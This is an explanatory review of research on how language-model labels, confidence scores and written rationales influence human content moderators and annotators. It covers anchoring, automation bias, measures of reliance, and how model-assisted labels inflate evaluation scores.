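# Language-model rationales in human content moderation: anchoring, single and dual formats, and advisory use

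## Human review, language-model rationales and the terms used

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and the law, and acting on the posts that break them. The best-known action is removal. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) explains that the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, also covers demoting a post, cutting off the money it earns and suspending the account behind it. Large platforms increasingly use software for this work and keep people for the posts that software handles badly. Some of those people now get help from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can process a post alongside a policy and write about both in ordinary prose.

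That help may include a rationale, which is a free-text argument the model writes for giving the post a particular label, such as hateful or not hateful. A rationale can point a reviewer to something they had missed, but if it is unsound, it can lead them to a wrong decision they would not have made alone.

### From flag to decision

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, uses "They look like aliens" as an example of a comment that nobody can judge without context, since "they" could be anyone. Suppose the comment appears under a local newspaper's photograph of a street festival organised by the town's Somali association, and the dancers at the front wear silver masks. The writer may mean the masks or the Somalis, since "alien" is also an old word for a foreigner.

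The comment can enter a review queue because a user reported it or because a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, flagged it. It can also return for review if its author appeals. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automated part works on the social network Bluesky. A commercial service called Hive scores images for various kinds of content, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. A score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the label "porn", and a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers "self-harm". An image that scores just below the threshold can go unlabelled even if the violation would be plain to a person. Bluesky automates six of its nine main labels in this way, and human moderators assign the other three, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". These three depend heavily on what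 a writer meant and about whom, so human moderators would decide whether to label the comment about aliens.

The moderator then opens the comment, looks at the photograph and the rest of the thread, and compares them with the policy, which can be long. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. The moderator reaches a verdict, violation or no violation, and the platform attaches a consequence to it.

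Thomas and colleagues list five ways to use a language model in this process. It can remove harmless posts from the queue before anyone sees them, which Meta said in 2024 it had begun doing. It can send urgent violations straight to enforcement, or decide a whole queue alone. It can check human verdicts afterwards, with disagreements going to further reviewers. Or it can assist reviewers during the decision, by highlighting passages or explaining why a post may break a rule. Only this last use shows the model's output to a moderator who has not yet decided, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it may lead reviewers to drift towards agreeing with the model.

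The fullest account of current practice in human review is *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by five Google engineers (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into four stages: producing labelled examples, detecting abuse, review and appeals, and auditing. For the review stage, it describes models that summarise long evidence, such as a video transcript or a comment thread, point to the policy clauses that may apply and draft an explanation. It separates easy cases, where speed and automation take priority, from hard ones that depend on cultural context or unclear intent, where the model supplies reasons and a person decides. If the person who posted the content appeals, a conversational agent can collect their account and condense it for the reviewer. Kath and colleagues also suggest using a model to check the moderator's written decision for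 vagueness or an unprofessional tone, an idea taken from a trial in academic peer review. Much of their material on review comes from research prototypes, so the survey is a better guide to what engineers are building than to how many moderators already work this way.

### Five outputs for one comment

"Model assistance" can mean several things. The simplest is a label, such as "hateful" for the festival comment, which gives the moderator an answer but can hide what it is based on. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy and an obscene taunt about Christ, one returned "intolerance", with a justification about the insult to Christians, and the other returned "rude", with a justification about the crude language. A bare label also risks anchoring, in which a judgment stays too close to an answer seen beforehand.

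A confidence score is a number, such as 0.62. Thomas and colleagues obtain theirs by asking the model whether a comment violates a policy and reading off the probability *p* that the next word of its output is "Yes". The platform chooses a threshold *T* and treats the comment as a violation when *p* > *T*. Lowering the threshold catches more real violations but also raises more false alarms. If the festival comment scores 0.62, it counts as a violation when *T* is 0.5 but not when *T* is 0.7. A score of 0.62 does not mean that 62 in 100 moderators would find the comment hateful.

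A policy clause is a passage from the rules. For example, Bluesky's guidelines forbid posts that "attack, harass, or incite hatred against individuals or groups" because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The moderator can look up the clause to confirm that it exists, but must still judge whether a remark about aliens is an attack. The choice of clause already favors one decision, because a moderator who sees the ban on discrimination begins with a different expectation than one who sees a note about satire.

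Background context describes the situation to the moderator without proposing a label. For example, the moderator might learn that the photograph shows a festival of the Somali association and that several dancers wear silver masks. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tried to get this kind of output by asking the model for the context of a tweet without mentioning hatefulness. A platform can retrieve the photograph and the earlier comments from its own records, but background that a model composes from the comment alone may be a guess.

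The rationale is the output that gives an argument for applying a label to a post, for example, that a comment is hateful *because* it likens immigrants to non-human creatures. It often appears in one block with other outputs. *LLM-Mod* (2024) was an early test of GPT-3.5 on posts from the discussion site Reddit, and the typical answer had a part headed "Judgment" and a part headed "Justification". One post asked what Alexander the Great would have conquered next had he lived longer. The judgment cited the history forum's rule against "what if" questions, and the justification explained that the question was hypothetical, so the answer combined a label, a clause and a rationale. If a moderator changes their mind after reading such a block, nobody can tell which part caused the change. Any experiment that shows people the whole block has the same problem.

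The label and the rationale can come from different models. In *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), several small models trained on Reddit removals vote on a comment, and a larger model, GPT-4o, then writes the explanation for the moderator.

### Moderators, annotators and two meanings of "error"

A moderator decides what happens to a post on a platform. Some moderators work for the platform or a contractor, and others, as on Reddit, are unpaid volunteers. An annotator labels posts for a dataset or a study, so labeling the festival comment hateful does not remove it from the platform. Many annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

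The same person can be both a moderator and an annotator. Thomas and colleagues describe reviewers at Google who handle user reports and appeals, and whose verdicts are also used to train and test classifiers. The roles differ in how much the person sees and in what happens as a result of their verdict. When researchers on Thomas's team rechecked 500 comments, they had only the text, while the original reviewers had been able to see the page and the conversation. The researchers had to mark some comments "missing context", giving "They look like aliens" as an example. Findings about annotators who judge isolated posts should therefore be applied to moderators with some caution.

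In the older method described in *Case as Judge* (2026), a platform turned its policy into guidelines, annotators applied the guidelines to thousands of posts, and a classifier learned from the results. With a language model, the platform can put the policy text directly into the prompt, the instructions the model receives, and change the text when the policy changes. This reduces the need for annotators in training, but somebody still has to produce the answers against which to test the model. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves, and they list the lack of expert moderators among its limitations. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) places language models in hybrid arrangements in which human moderators work with them and oversee them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) supports keeping human moderators because moderation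 depends on context, time and intention, and a model's output reflects past language more than how a particular community uses words now.

Whether a label can be wrong depends on what the annotator was asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, and the paper's example prompt is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one set of rules whether or not they agree with them, and the example prompt is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines attached.

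Suppose two annotators disagree about the festival comment. Under prescriptive labelling, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines do not cover the case and need repair. Under descriptive labelling, both may have answered correctly because they hold different beliefs about what is hateful, or one may have misread the comment, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. A majority vote is a reasonable way to reduce mistakes in prescriptive labelling, but in descriptive labelling it discards the minority views that the labels were meant to record.

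A moderator's task is prescriptive, so *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for any dataset meant to support a moderation system. But Röttger and colleagues concede that no guideline covers every post. In practice, people still use personal judgment for posts the guidelines don't cover, and ambiguous posts are the most likely to be among them.

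Overreliance means accepting model output when it is wrong, so an experiment can measure it only if there is a right answer. If a rationale moves someone from "not hateful" to "hateful" and the policy determines the correct label, the change is an improvement or an error. If the question was how the person feels, it is a change of opinion, and the researcher can only compare it with the unaided baseline, the judgments people make on the same posts without any model output. Many datasets fall between these two cases. Wang and colleagues took their tweets from a collection in which three annotators had labelled each one and the majority had decided the final label. They chose 100 tweets so that the annotators had been unanimous on half and split on the other half. On a split tweet, a judgment counted as wrong may only be one that two of the three annotators disagreed with.

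### Why show a rationale at all

The first argument for rationales is that they can make implied meaning explicit. The festival comment contains no slur, and a moderator in a hurry could approve it without noticing the second sense of "alien". Kath and colleagues point to methods in which the model names the group a post targets and states what the post implies before assigning a label. The moderator can then accept or reject that written interpretation.

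Rationales might also make decisions more consistent. Thomas and colleagues note that two reviewers can reach different verdicts because their expertise or cultural norms differ, or because a policy has just changed. A model that receives the same policy text every time could give them a common starting point. But *Case as Judge* warns that small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter a model's decision about the same post. A shared starting point also means that a bad argument reaches every moderator on the queue.

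Moderators also need to work quickly. When *LLM-Mod* appeared, the Reddit forum r/AskReddit had 44.7 million members and 33 moderators. Speed is a weaker argument for rationales than it looks, because a rationale is more text to read. Half of the comments in the Google dataset had 11 words or fewer, and the festival comment has four. A rationale longer than the post can save time only if it spares the moderator a search through the policy or the thread.

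Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about decisions against their posts and to explain those decisions. Wisniak lists drafting these notices among the possible uses of language models. Unlike a rationale for the moderator, a notice is written for the user and comes after the decision. If a platform uses the same text for both, it gives the user an argument written before the moderator had looked at the post and presents it as the moderator's reasons.

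### No rationale, one rationale or two

Experiments on rationales mostly compare three displays. With no rationale, people judge the post by itself. A single rationale gives the argument for one label only, which can be either label. A dual rationale gives an argument for the label and an argument against it, side by side or one after the other. Wang and colleagues used all of these, with the two arguments side by side in the dual version, and added a display that gave only background context. For the festival comment the three main displays could look like this:

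| Display | What the moderator sees with "They look like aliens" |
|---|---|
| No rationale | The photograph and the thread, without any model output |
| Single rationale | "This comment is hateful because it describes members of an immigrant community as aliens. The word presents them as less than human and as outsiders in the town." |
| Dual rationale | "This comment is hateful because it describes members of an immigrant community as aliens. The word presents them as less than human and as outsiders in the town." Beside it: "This comment is not hateful because the dancers in the photograph wear silver masks. The writer is describing the costumes and does not mention anyone's origin." |

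The first display provides an unaided baseline only if the screen shows no model output. If it still shows "hateful, 0.62", the comparison measures only what a rationale adds to a label and a score. The argument for "hateful" is worded identically in the second and third displays, so a difference between the judgments they produce would come from adding the opposing argument.

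## Anchoring on a suggested label

A moderator who opens the festival comment and sees "hateful" at the top of the screen has a suggested answer before looking at the photograph. Research on numerical estimates gives a reason to worry about this. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. People who start from different values therefore end with different estimates, each too close to its starting point. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring.

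Their best-known demonstration used a wheel of fortune. Participants had to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The experimenters spun the wheel in front of them to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100, asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower, and then asked them to reach an estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Offering money for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

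An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there.

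A suggested label differs from the wheel in two ways. First, a moderator can't adjust "hateful" by a few points, so the label's influence has to be found in other behaviour, such as how hard a moderator looks for a second reading or how many moderators out of a hundred choose removal. Second, the label carries information. Any movement towards the wheel's number is a mistake because the number is arbitrary, but a model that has processed the comment and the policy is usually right more often than chance, so a sensible moderator should move towards its answer to some extent. Calling this movement anchoring implies that it is larger than the label justifies, and counting how often people agree with the model cannot establish that.

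### Other routes to the same answer

Suppose a moderator would have kept the festival comment, but removes it after seeing the label "hateful" and a rationale about the word "alien". The rationale may have persuaded them by raising the older meaning of the word, which they had not considered. The same point from a colleague would then have had the same effect. Such persuasion can still lead to a wrong decision, since bad arguments persuade people too, but it depends on the content of the rationale, whereas anchoring requires only the suggested label.

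Automation bias is deference to the source of a suggestion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) link it to a belief that the system is superior to its user. A moderator with this bias removes a comment because a machine produced the label, and would give less weight to the same label from a new colleague.

The moderator may also be right to switch. Suppose a moderator working alone decides 70% of yes-or-no cases correctly, a model decides 85% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is right and the moderator wrong in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. They therefore disagree in 36% of cases, and the model is right in 71% of those (25.5/36). A moderator who has no other way of telling who is right does best by switching every time, even though 29%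 of the switches will be mistakes.

The usual definition of overreliance, accepting model output when it is wrong, counts all those mistakes against the moderator. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction that this definition can produce. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it looks as if they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who break down the errors often find that most came from accepting bad advice, which looks as if they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues propose to measure a person's reliance level as a probability:

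γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They compare γ with the level a perfectly rational person would choose with the same information, and count someone as overrelying only if their γ is above that level. The moderator in the example who always switches does not overrely, because switching was the best available policy.

Real moderators have more information than two error rates, because they can read the comment and look at the masks. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from the best achievable result into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases, as when a moderator accepts "hateful" for the remark about costumes and rejects it for a real attack. The two losses call for different remedies. A moderator who misjudges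 the model's accuracy may only need to see how accurate it is on test cases. One who knows its accuracy but does not examine individual posts needs a stronger incentive to do so, or a display that makes checking easier.

### Comparisons that tell them apart

To test whether a rationale influences reviewers beyond the label it supports, researchers can show some reviewers the label alone. If reviewers who see only "hateful" shift their judgments toward that label as much as reviewers who also see an argument for it, the argument had no additional effect on their judgments.

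*ComplLLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which 232 crowdworkers judged whether conversations between people and language models were toxic. Each worker saw 28 conversations, seven with each of four kinds of help. All four kinds included the labels another group of annotators had given the conversation, so the experiment had no unaided baseline. Workers were right 48.2% of the time when they also saw a model's predicted label without reasons, and 49.8% of the time without the prediction, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when they instead saw written cues that a language model had picked out of the conversation. The researchers calculated that the bare prediction was the most informative help on offer, so participants seem to have made little use of it. This is a reason not to assume that every label is a powerful anchor, although participants here already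 had the annotators' labels to weigh against the model's.

In a more demanding test, researchers show two groups of reviewers the same post, giving one group an argument for removing it and the other an argument for keeping it. Differences between posts then cannot explain differences between verdicts. If the policy settles the case, only one argument supports the correct answer, so reviewers who follow whichever argument they receive cannot all be right. Researchers can repeat the test with only the labels "remove" and "keep" to measure how much of the gap the labels can produce by themselves, and attribute the rest to the reasons. To test for automation bias, they can keep the label the same and change only what they tell reviewers about its origin. The closest copy of the wheel of fortune would be a label drawn at random in front of the reviewer.

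Researchers can also record a person's judgment before the model output appears. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected judgments in steps. Some annotation projects do the same as a precaution. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled multilingual texts for what they reveal about the speaker, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had given their own.

With a judgment from before and one from after, it is possible to separate useful changes of mind from harmful ones. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two ratios for this, which Schemmer and colleagues had defined in 2023:

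- Relative AI reliance = cases the person corrected after seeing the advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the correct answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

If a moderator is initially wrong on 40 posts that the model labels correctly, and switches to the correct label on 30, their relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. If the same moderator is initially right on 20 posts that the model labels incorrectly, and keeps their own label on 8, their relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. A moderator who always adopts the model's label scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and the scores are reversed for one who never adopts it. High scores on both measures require telling good advice from bad, which neither of these two moderators does.

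A moderator's first judgment can also act as an anchor. Someone who has just clicked "keep" may stick with that choice after seeing the label. Before-and-after experiments may therefore underestimate how much a label influences moderators who see it from the start.

### Influence and accuracy

Influence is a measure of how far rationales move people, regardless of whether they move them in the right direction:

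*I* = mean judgment with a rationale for removal − mean judgment with a rationale for keeping

Both terms must use the same posts, and no reviewer should see both versions of a post. The judgment can be a rating on a scale, or 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". If 70% of reviewers would remove the festival comment after reading the argument about immigrants, and 40% after reading the argument about masks, the influence is 0.30. Adding an unaided baseline shows how much each rationale changed the result. If 45% remove the comment without any model output, the first rationale raised removals by 25 points and the second lowered them by only 5. The calculation does not use people's ratings of how plausible a rationale is.

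Overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *e* be its error rate, *R* the reviewers' accuracy on posts where the model is right, and *W* their accuracy on posts where it is wrong. Then:

*A* = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*

Suppose reviewers working alone are right on 80% of posts, both among those the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. With the model's help, they are right on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the model is wrong on 10% of posts, the reviewers' overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 89.5%, up from 80%. But their accuracy has halved on the posts the model gets wrong, where the platform most needs them. If the model's error rate is above about 27%, the reviewers would be more accurate overall without its help.

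For yes-or-no verdicts with a correct answer, influence and accuracy are connected. Let every post appear with a rationale for each side. On a post that breaks the rules, the share of reviewers voting to remove it is their accuracy, and that share differs between the right rationale and the wrong one by exactly the influence. On a harmless post the same difference appears in the share voting to keep it. So *I* = *R* − *W*, and the formula for accuracy becomes:

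*A* = *R* − *e* × *I*

In the example the influence is 0.55, so every ten extra wrong rationales per hundred posts lead to 5.5 fewer correct decisions. The equation also shows how a reviewer could benefit from rationales without being swayed by which side they support. If a reviewer ignores them, the influence is zero and accuracy stays at the unaided baseline. The influence is also near zero for a reviewer who uses them as a list of things to check, and checks well, but that reviewer is right more often than the baseline. A large influence means that decisions depend more than they should on which side a rationale supports, though it does not show whether the label or the argument was responsible.

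On a working platform, the model argues for only one side of each post. Its errors fall on particular posts, many of which people may also find hard, so *W* should be compared with unaided accuracy on those same posts. Experimenters usually have to arrange the errors. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 people a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to report illegal content under the right legal provision. For those with AI help, the assistance was correct on one illegal post and deliberately wrong on the other. This design yields as much data on *W* as on *R*, with an error rate of 50% on the illegal posts. A platform can put its own error rate into the formula, but this assumes that reviewers would trust a model just as much if it failed less often.

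*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why *R* and *W* should be kept separate. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The AI was right in 75% of cases whether or not the two conclusions matched, so a match was no sign that it was right. Participants who saw a match nevertheless followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When an AI is right 75% of the time, following it more often in this way can raise people's overall score without making them any better at spotting errors.

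### Suggested labels on community conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured what happens when people review labels proposed by a language model. They hired 410 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, who produced over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded group conversations. The excerpts averaged just under 600 characters. In the main set, New Yorkers talked in 2022 about what had helped them during the pandemic and how they had decided about vaccination. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" for an influence on a health decision or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about the vaccine. Each of the 200 excerpts went to five annotators in every condition.

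A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as coloured highlighting on the boxes. These groups were told they could use the suggestions to help them. No one took part in more than one condition.

To compare the groups, Schroeder and colleagues calculated how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also given. If *S* is the set of labels that GPT-4 suggested for an excerpt and *H* the set that enough annotators ticked, the overlap is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in *S*. When GPT-4 suggests "Employers" and "Family & Friends" and the annotators settle on "Employers" alone, the overlap is 50%. The result depends on how many of the five had to tick a label for it to count:

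| Annotators who ticked the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions (range over the three forms) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Agreement among all five rose most, to 38%, when the boxes were already highlighted. Effort might contribute to such effects, since Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that annotators correct pre-filled answers less often when they must supply the right value for any error they flag. Text suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, produced 65% overlap at the three-of-five threshold.

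Annotators rated the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI, and overlap rose sharply in both cases. This counts against automation bias as the main cause, although some annotators who weren't told may have guessed.

Annotators who had GPT-4's suggestions also worked more slowly, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question that asked the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they did no better than the control group on test questions with well-established answers.

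The annotators saw no reasons, so persuasive reasons cannot explain the shift. It is harder to say whether anchoring does, because Schroeder and colleagues never showed anyone deliberately wrong or opposite suggestions and had no independent record of the correct labels. The majority vote of unaided crowdworkers can be wrong, particularly as these crowdworkers agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree. Some of the extra labels may have been improvements, since a person facing 20 boxes will overlook a few and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* reports such cases, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that annotators had not marked as a sign of a vegetarian speaker until the model suggested it.

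A shift this large is still hard to attribute to reminders alone. If reminders explained all of it, the unaided majority would have missed about half of the labels GPT-4 proposed, and GPT-4 would have been right about nearly all of them. More plausibly, annotators accepted many labels that were merely defensible. The label "hateful" is also defensible for the festival comment, and a moderator could let it stand without being convinced.

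It is unclear how far this carries over to moderation. The task used excerpts about vaccines and food banks rather than posts judged under a platform's policy, and choosing from 20 overlapping themes leaves more room for suggestion than a yes-or-no verdict. In the toxicity experiment, which asked for a yes-or-no verdict, showing the label alone made no visible difference to accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may be especially susceptible to suggested labels, and that experts might depart from them more confidently.

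### Grading a model with its own suggestions

Researchers usually test a model by comparing its labels with human ones that they treat as correct, the ground truth. A common score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the ground truth, with recall, the share of the ground truth that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against two versions of the ground truth. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority label of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the majority label of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The score rose because annotators had adopted some of GPT-4's labels, which then became part of the ground truth.

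Suppose GPT-4 gives the label "Employers" to 20 excerpts, and a majority of unaided annotators also gives it to 20, with 8 excerpts in common. Precision and recall are both 8 ÷ 20, so F1 is 0.40. If a new group reviews GPT-4's suggestions and also settles on 20 excerpts, 16 of which match GPT-4's, F1 doubles to 0.80 even though the model has not changed. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the answer key was made using its own suggestions.

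The distortion also affects any conclusion drawn from the labels. The annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they were given GPT-4's text suggestions. A health department reading the second result would get a quite different picture of how people made their decisions.

This problem is older than language models. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied it with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their five annotators were students at MIT with months of training and practice. For 360 sentences they produced three answer keys, one by reviewing a person's annotation and two by correcting the output of a parser, either Turbo or RBG. The scores below give the percentage of words that each parser linked correctly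 to the rest of the sentence:

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key made from its own output. To test whether the parser-based keys were any better, Berzak and colleagues showed each disagreement to a student who had not worked on the sentence, without revealing where the answers came from. These judges preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of answer. So trained people, not just crowdworkers, had let through machine errors that a fresh reader could recognise. These errors were mostly in answers that only one parser had given. When both parsers had given the same answer and a reviewer had approved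 it, the judges showed little preference for the human alternative.

Agreement among assisted annotators is misleading for a related reason. Researchers often treat agreement as a sign of reliability because people who judge separately and reach the same answer are probably responding to something in the text. Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion are no longer judging separately. If five people accept every suggested label without reading, they agree perfectly, even when 40% of the labels are wrong. Schroeder and colleagues therefore warn that high agreement among assisted annotators supports the labels only if there are other reasons to think the model is more accurate than the people. The same applies when a second moderator confirms a removal after reading the same rationale as the first.

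Hiding the model's answers from the people who write the reference labels avoids this problem. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, and German TikTok comments about immigration. Crowdworkers labelled the comments from scratch, answering whether each one referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Their labels confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile when it answered the same two questions, and 49% of those it marked when it answered a single overall question. An expert who had not seen the crowd's labels then checked 120 comments and agreed with the majority on 88%. If the crowdworkers had been reviewing GPT-5.2's labels instead, they might well have accepted many of the ones they did not confirm, and the model would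 have seemed more accurate.

Testing against labels made without a model can also produce results that favour the model. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole collection beat classifiers trained on the smaller set of human labels in three of four comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost. That finding is credible because the model did not influence the test labels. Platforms face the same choice between independent and model-influenced labels when they use moderators' verdicts as test data for classifiers, as Google does. A verdict made with a model's label or rationale on the screen is partly the model's, so the platform needs a random sample of posts that moderators judge without any model output.

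## How a single rationale moves a judgment

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators adopted many of GPT-4's tags without seeing a reason for any of them. A rationale adds the reason. Next to the festival comment, the rationale "because it describes members of an immigrant community as aliens" draws attention to one word of the comment and away from the silver masks in the photograph. It gives the moderator an interpretation before they have considered that the word might refer to costumes. It also makes the label look as if someone had already checked the comment and found the offence.

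That appearance affects whether people want to ask follow-up questions. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. When the system gave only its answer, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer and 65% about a wrong one. When it added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, both figures fell to about 28%. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Explained answers averaged 5.52 when correct and 5.51 when wrong.

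Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and an explanation separately. Their 27 participants worked on visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to identify. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from another system. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after participants saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

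In some tasks, reasons seem to add nothing to the effect of advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people on the track below. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When ChatGPT advised pushing without giving an argument, 77% thought it was right. The differences between advice with and without an argument could be due to chance.

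### Explanations of implied prejudice

In moderation, unlike in a trolley problem, the reviewer may simply have missed something. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) presents explanations designed for this situation. In one of its posts, the writer asks for one of the boys to carry something out because it is "too heavy for you". The post contains no insult, but it implies that women are weak. A BiasX explanation names the group the post targets, here women, and states the implied stereotype. For a harmless post that looks offensive, it gives a reason to leave the post alone, for example that the writer swears without expressing prejudice.

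Zhang and colleagues asked 454 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as moderators and label the same 30 posts. Ten posts were subtly toxic, ten were harmless but easy to mistake for toxic, and ten were easy to judge. The labels were "Allow", "Lenient" for rough language without prejudice, "Moderate" for stereotypes and other prejudice, and "Block" for hate speech or encouragement of violence. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four conditions: the post alone, the post with the name of the targeted group as generated by GPT-3.5, the post with the targeted group and a full explanation from GPT-3.5, or the post with a targeted group and explanation written by two of the researchers.

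The annotators did not see a suggested label, but the explanations largely revealed it, since the line for the targeted group read "N/A" if the post was supposed to be harmless. GPT-3.5 had also generated a verdict, offensive or not, before each explanation, so the explanation supported a label that was already fixed.

| What annotators saw | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All 30 posts | Median time per post |
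|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 s |
| Targeted group | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 s |
| Group and GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 s |
| Group and expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 s |

Accuracy here is the share of judgments in which the annotator chose the right one of the four labels, so random guessing would give 25%. Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on harmless posts that look toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones. Over all 30 posts, annotators with GPT-3.5's explanations were no more accurate than annotators with no help, and took over four seconds longer on a typical post.

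Much of the difference came from errors in GPT-3.5's explanations, which were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues merged the four labels into two, counting "Allow" and "Lenient" as not toxic and the others as toxic. By this measure, annotators were right about subtly toxic posts 56.4% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the experts' explanations, which were always correct.

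These figures give a rough estimate of influence using the formula *A* = *R* − *e* × *I*. If people respond to a correct explanation the same way whoever wrote it, *R* is 64.1 and *e* is 0.4, so 56.4 = 64.1 − 0.4 × *I*, and *I* is about 19 points. Annotators would have been right on about 64% of the posts that GPT-3.5 explained correctly and about 45% of the others. The estimate assumes that all ten posts were equally hard, which they surely were not.

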